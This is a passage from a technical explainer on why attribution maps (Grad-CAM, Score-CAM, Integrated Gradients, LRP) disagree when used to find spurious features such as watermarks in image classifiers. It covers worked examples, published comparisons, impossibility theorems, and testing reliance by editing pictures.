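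File records are more useful than an attribution map for finding a bias nobody has named in advance. An evaluator who knows which scanner or hospital produced each picture can compare the classifier's accuracy across every combination of source and label. In the tissue experiment, the accuracy gap was 40 percentage points for the biased ResNet50 and 28 for the one trained on nearly balanced data. The 28-point gap suggests that balancing the recorded source does not remove every difference between groups.

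## Why the methods disagree and how to settle it

Two attribution maps of the same prediction may differ, with only one marking the tag. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Often both maps are calculated correctly and differ because the methods measure different things. This can be shown by hand with a two-input model.

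### One model, four maps

Let x₁ be the object and x₂ the tag, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The output for "horse" is

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

| Picture | Output |
|---|---|
| object and tag | 1 |
| object only | 1 |
| tag only | 1 |
| neither | 0 |

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this network to show how gradients can miss evidence. For the picture with both features, the four methods give the following scores, if each input counts as its own feature map:

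| Method | Object | Tag | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero |
| Score-CAM | 0.5 | 0.5 | each feature alone gives an output of 1, so the two weights are equal |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0 | 0 | the ReLU unit has the value 0, so the constant 1 in the output absorbs all the relevance |

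Removing only the tag doesn't change the output, so the classifier doesn't rely on the tag in this picture, and the two blank maps are correct there. But they are blank at the object too, although removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0, so they leave the whole prediction unexplained. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a cow would raise the output for "horse" from 0 to 1, and the maps that mark the tag are more useful to an evaluator worried about such errors.

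A vote among the methods would not help, because here it ends in a tie. The two blank maps are also not independent evidence. In a ReLU network, LRP's epsilon rule with a negligible ε amounts to multiplying the input by the gradient, and Grad-CAM uses the same gradient.

Photographs often contain redundant evidence of this kind, as the dog-and-bird pictures did. Maps of a network trained on those pictures can differ in how they highlight the background even if every method works as designed.

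### Settings that change the map

With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients compares the picture with one that has neither feature. If the baseline is the same picture without the tag, x₁ stays at 1 along the whole path, the gradient is zero throughout, and the tag's score falls from 0.5 to 0. Both scores are correct, but the first is for removing both features and the second is for removing only the tag.

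Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, varied the baseline on simulated tabular data with known effects. They trained a network to predict Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, with X₂ averaging 2. Integrated Gradients typically gave X₂ a score of about 2 when the baseline was zero, and scores centred on about 0 when the baseline was each feature's average. The two sets of scores rise and fall together across cases, but in a single case X₂ may rank near the top with one baseline and near the bottom with the other. In images, inverting the colour code had a similar effect on the watermark.

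**LRP rule.** The following formula gives the same outputs as the original for any inputs that are not negative:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The epsilon rule still gives both features 0. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives the two networks different maps, even though they behave identically. Both features get 0 in the original network but 0.5 each in the rewritten one, because the rule drops the second ReLU unit, whose contribution is negative, and passes all the relevance through the first.

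Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of LRP rule matters in full-sized networks. They scored the maps much as Focus does, but on grids of four ImageNet pictures from different classes, so the chance level was 0.25. They used only pictures that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. In most convolutional layers they applied a rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, controlled by a setting γ. At γ = 0 this is the epsilon rule, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1. LRP located the right picture poorly with γ at 0.01 or below, especially at pixel level, but did well with higher values on both VGG19 and ResNet-152.

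That doesn't make a high γ more faithful. Rao and colleagues suggest that dropping negative contributions carries the last layer's signs down to the pixels, so the pixel map is good where the last layer's map was good but leaves out part of the calculation. They also show that, under such rules, pixels with no influence on the output can receive high relevance. The size of ε also matters in most networks, but not in the two-input case, where no relevance reaches the inputs whatever ε is.

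Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while Integrated Gradients explains all of it. To compare them fairly, Rao and colleagues applied every method at the same layers, treating everything before the chosen layer as fixed preprocessing. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients located the right picture about as well as Grad-CAM. At the input, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM did very badly. The trends for Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients held on seven convolutional networks. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the large gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in the mosaic tests of Arias-Duart and colleagues, which also used only positive attribution.

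**Resolution.** Smoothing also brought the methods closer together. When Rao and colleagues smoothed pixel-level Integrated Gradients on VGG19, the rank correlation between its localisation scores and Grad-CAM's rose from 0.3 to 0.78. With their widest filter, 257 pixels across on a grid of 448 × 448 pixels, smoothed Integrated Gradients outperformed Grad-CAM.

This agreement would be a poor reason to trust the maps if the suspected feature is small. The widest filter has a standard deviation of about 64 pixels. If a map put all its attribution on a tag of 20 × 10 pixels, the filter would lower the peak more than a hundredfold and spread the attribution over at least a quarter of the grid. The two methods would then agree on a large patch that a reader could not recognise as a tag.

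**Class and sign.** Suppose the same network has a second output, ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), for "not horse". Integrated Gradients gives the object and the tag −0.5 each for this output. Score-CAM gives them 0.5 each, as it did for "horse". This is because each feature alone produces the same output, and the softmax turns equal scores into equal positive weights. Taking absolute values would also make the Integrated Gradients maps for the two classes identical.

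The grids test this directly, since a map should move to a different picture when the evaluator asks about a different class. At the input layer, the CAM methods highlighted edges in all four pictures regardless of class, except for Layer-CAM, a variant without pooled weights. In a separate example, a picture of a dog and a wolf, the unsmoothed product of gradient and input was concentrated around both animals. After smoothing that kept the signs, only the dog had positive attribution.

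**Pooling over positions.** In the grid test with separate classification heads, Rao and colleagues put a second picture of the same class in the opposite corner. Grad-CAM marked both pictures, although only one could influence the output. Score-CAM made the same error because it gives each feature map a single weight. Integrated Gradients made almost no such errors. If a network uses a hospital token in one corner and ignores a similar mark elsewhere, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM could highlight both.

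### Rankings on newer networks

Settings that worked in one study may give different results on another network. A comparison published by Nishankar and colleagues in August 2026 shows how large the differences can be. They used eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures with outlines of the objects. ResNet-50 is purely convolutional, and the other seven networks are transformers or hybrids.

Two tests measure location. The box test is the pointing game with a box around the object as the mask. The outline test is RMA with the object's exact outline as the mask. A random pixel passes the box test about 61% of the time, while a random map scores 0.18 on the outline test.

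| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Integrated Gradients, box | SmoothGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
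| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM led the box test on ResNet-50 and on four of the seven other networks. It did not lead on PVT-v2 or on the two EfficientViT networks, which combine information from all parts of the picture using linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute. In a check on 20 pictures, the last feature maps of one EfficientViT network were much flatter than those of Swin-B, which may be why Grad-CAM's peak often missed the object. On the outline test, VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

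The method rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 across pairs of networks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.17. With only eight networks, the statistical test could confirm only one pattern in the box results, that SmoothGrad ranks above both the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input.

The software also affects the results. On ViT-B/16, a measure of how much Grad-CAM maps change under slight image noise was 1.94 in the main tests and 0.27 in a rerun with different code. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the gap to the implementation and the choice of layer.

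The study planted no bias and scored maps by how well they matched objects, so a map that correctly showed the model using the background would have lost points. It also took absolute values of all the maps, left out Score-CAM, and tested LRP only on ViT-B/16, in a version made for transformers.

A standard perturbation test may not settle a disagreement between methods either. The researchers repeatedly altered random sets of 224 pixels and checked whether altering sets with more attribution changed the output more. The average correlations were all between −0.07 and 0.09 and did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57). Each set covered only 0.4% of the picture, so altering one may have barely changed the output. Larger sets might separate the methods better.

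### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better settings cannot remove every ambiguity. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a limit for all methods that satisfy completeness and *linearity*, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the same score as it would if its function were the whole model.

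The theorem concerns someone who sees only a feature's score and wants to know how the output responds when that feature changes within some range around its present value. It makes two assumptions:

- At least part of the baseline lies outside that range, as a black baseline does for small changes to a bright tag.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

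To apply the theorem to spurious features, take two groups of models. In one, the output does not respond to changes in the watermark within the range. In the other, it responds by at least some amount ε. The user applies any rule to the score to decide which group a model belongs to. Let the *specificity* be the rule's lowest chance of being right about any unresponsive model, and the *sensitivity* its lowest chance of being right about any responsive one. Then

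specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, so no rule based on the score can guarantee anything better.

The proof changes the model's behavior on inputs the user doesn't examine. Let f(t) be the model's output when a tag has strength t, from 0 (absent, the baseline) to 1 (as in the picture). With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), regardless of the values f takes between those points.

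| Model | Score for the tag | Change in output when the tag fades from 1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 1 | −0.5 |
| f(t) = min(2t, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| f(t) = 2·\|t − ½\| | 0 | −1 |
| f(t) = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tag can score 1 whether or not the model responds to fading, and the same is true of a score of 0. In general, one can keep the function fixed near the picture and change it elsewhere to produce any score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the rich class includes models that depend only on the tag, and the method must give the tag the same score in those models as in the one-feature case.

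The result is narrower than its title suggests, because it describes the worst case over a whole class of models, not how often maps mislead people about ordinary classifiers. It also concerns changes that do not reach the baseline. In all four rows of the table, the score equals the effect of removing the tag completely, which is how reliance is defined here. The two can differ when a second feature is involved. In the two-input model, the tag's score was 0.5, but removing the tag had no effect. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, because they are not complete, but they are not guaranteed to do better.

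The theorem also does not settle what happens when the possible models are more limited. For a linear model, the scores reveal its behaviour. The plain gradient is reliable for any smooth model if the changes are small enough. But scores can be wrong even for simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for random curves of the form axⁿ − x and certain baselines, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the slope of the curve at least a quarter of the time.

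The researchers also tested networks trained on real data, which might behave more regularly than the worst case. On three datasets of small images, they changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tried to predict from the attribution scores which pixels affected the output most. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing, but so did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME. A change of up to 10% in one pixel is a much fainter signal than a whole tag, so this experiment provides little evidence about how well maps detect a visible watermark.

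The researchers propose querying the model repeatedly instead. If the output responds by ε somewhere in a range of length δ, and its slope never exceeds L, the response must extend over a stretch of the range. They calculate that n random queries find it with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries have a 92% chance of at least one success. The number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels that may change independently, the researchers estimate that roughly 20,000 queries are needed for a probability above 90%. An evaluator who already suspects a particular tag can avoid this increase by changing all the tag's pixels together.

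### Settling a disagreement by editing pictures

Before editing anything, an evaluator should check that the two maps are comparable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends confirming that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, then comparing their baselines and how they remove features, and then measuring the error in each approximation by rerunning it with more steps or samples. A difference counts as a real disagreement only if it remains after these checks. The remaining steps test what the classifier does.

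1. **Turn the maps into a hypothesis.** It should name a feature, a class and a direction, such as "the tag raises the score for 'horse'". A patch that only one method marks is still worth testing, since the other method may have missed it.

2. **Add and remove the feature, alone and together with others.** For an object and a tag, this means making all four versions of each picture. Their outputs show whether the features interact:

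   interaction = f(both) − f(object only) − f(tag only) + f(neither)

In the two-input model this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A negative value means the features partly replace each other as evidence. If the classifier required both features, the outputs would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction would be +1. A value of zero means the two effects add up.

3. **Measure the change on many pictures.** The evaluator should record how often the predicted class changes and by how much the class score changes, because probabilities can hide large effects. If the difference between two class scores falls from 12 to 7, the probability of the leading class falls by less than 0.001. Pictures from other classes belong in the test as well, since a tag that does nothing on a clear picture of a horse may turn a cow into a "horse". If none of 100 pictures changes class, the true rate could still be about 3%.

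4. **Compare with a reference model.** If the same edits change 30% of predictions in the suspect model and 28% in the reference model, most of the effect probably comes from the disturbance and not from a learned shortcut. If no reference model is available, pasting in a meaningless patch of the same size and contrast gives a rougher comparison.

5. **Rehearse on a planted bias of the same kind.** For the rehearsal that Zhou and colleagues recommend, the planted feature should match the suspected one in size, contrast, position and frequency, because success with a sharp tag says little about a blurred background. If the maps miss the planted feature, a clean map of the real classifier is no reassurance. The rehearsal should include the edits too, to check that they recover the known reliance.

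When the maps and the edits conflict, the edits should normally take precedence, because a model's reliance on a feature is defined by how its output changes when that feature changes. This holds only if the edit changes the intended feature and little else.

### When edits mislead

Like the overwriting in AOPC, a grey rectangle placed over a tag by hand may change the output only because the rectangle is unfamiliar. A generative model can fill the gap more naturally, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the evaluator then has to check that model too. It may leave its own traces or change the surroundings as well as the tag.

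Adding a feature is often safer than removing one, because an evaluator who pastes a tag onto an untagged picture doesn't have to guess what lies underneath. Removing a translucent watermark without guessing requires the original picture. Backgrounds are difficult to add or remove, because replacing a meadow with a road also changes the colours, the lighting and the edges around the animal. A trace left by a scanner has no edge to cut along, and filtering it out may also blur the signs of disease.

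Redundant features can mislead the evaluator even when the edits are perfect. Suppose a hurdle is also enough to make the classifier predict "horse", as may have been the case for some of the riding pictures. If a hurdle remains, removing both the object and the tag won't change the prediction, and the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the classifier uses neither. Testing every combination of k features requires 2ᵏ versions of each picture, or 1,024 for ten features, and still covers only the features someone has thought of.
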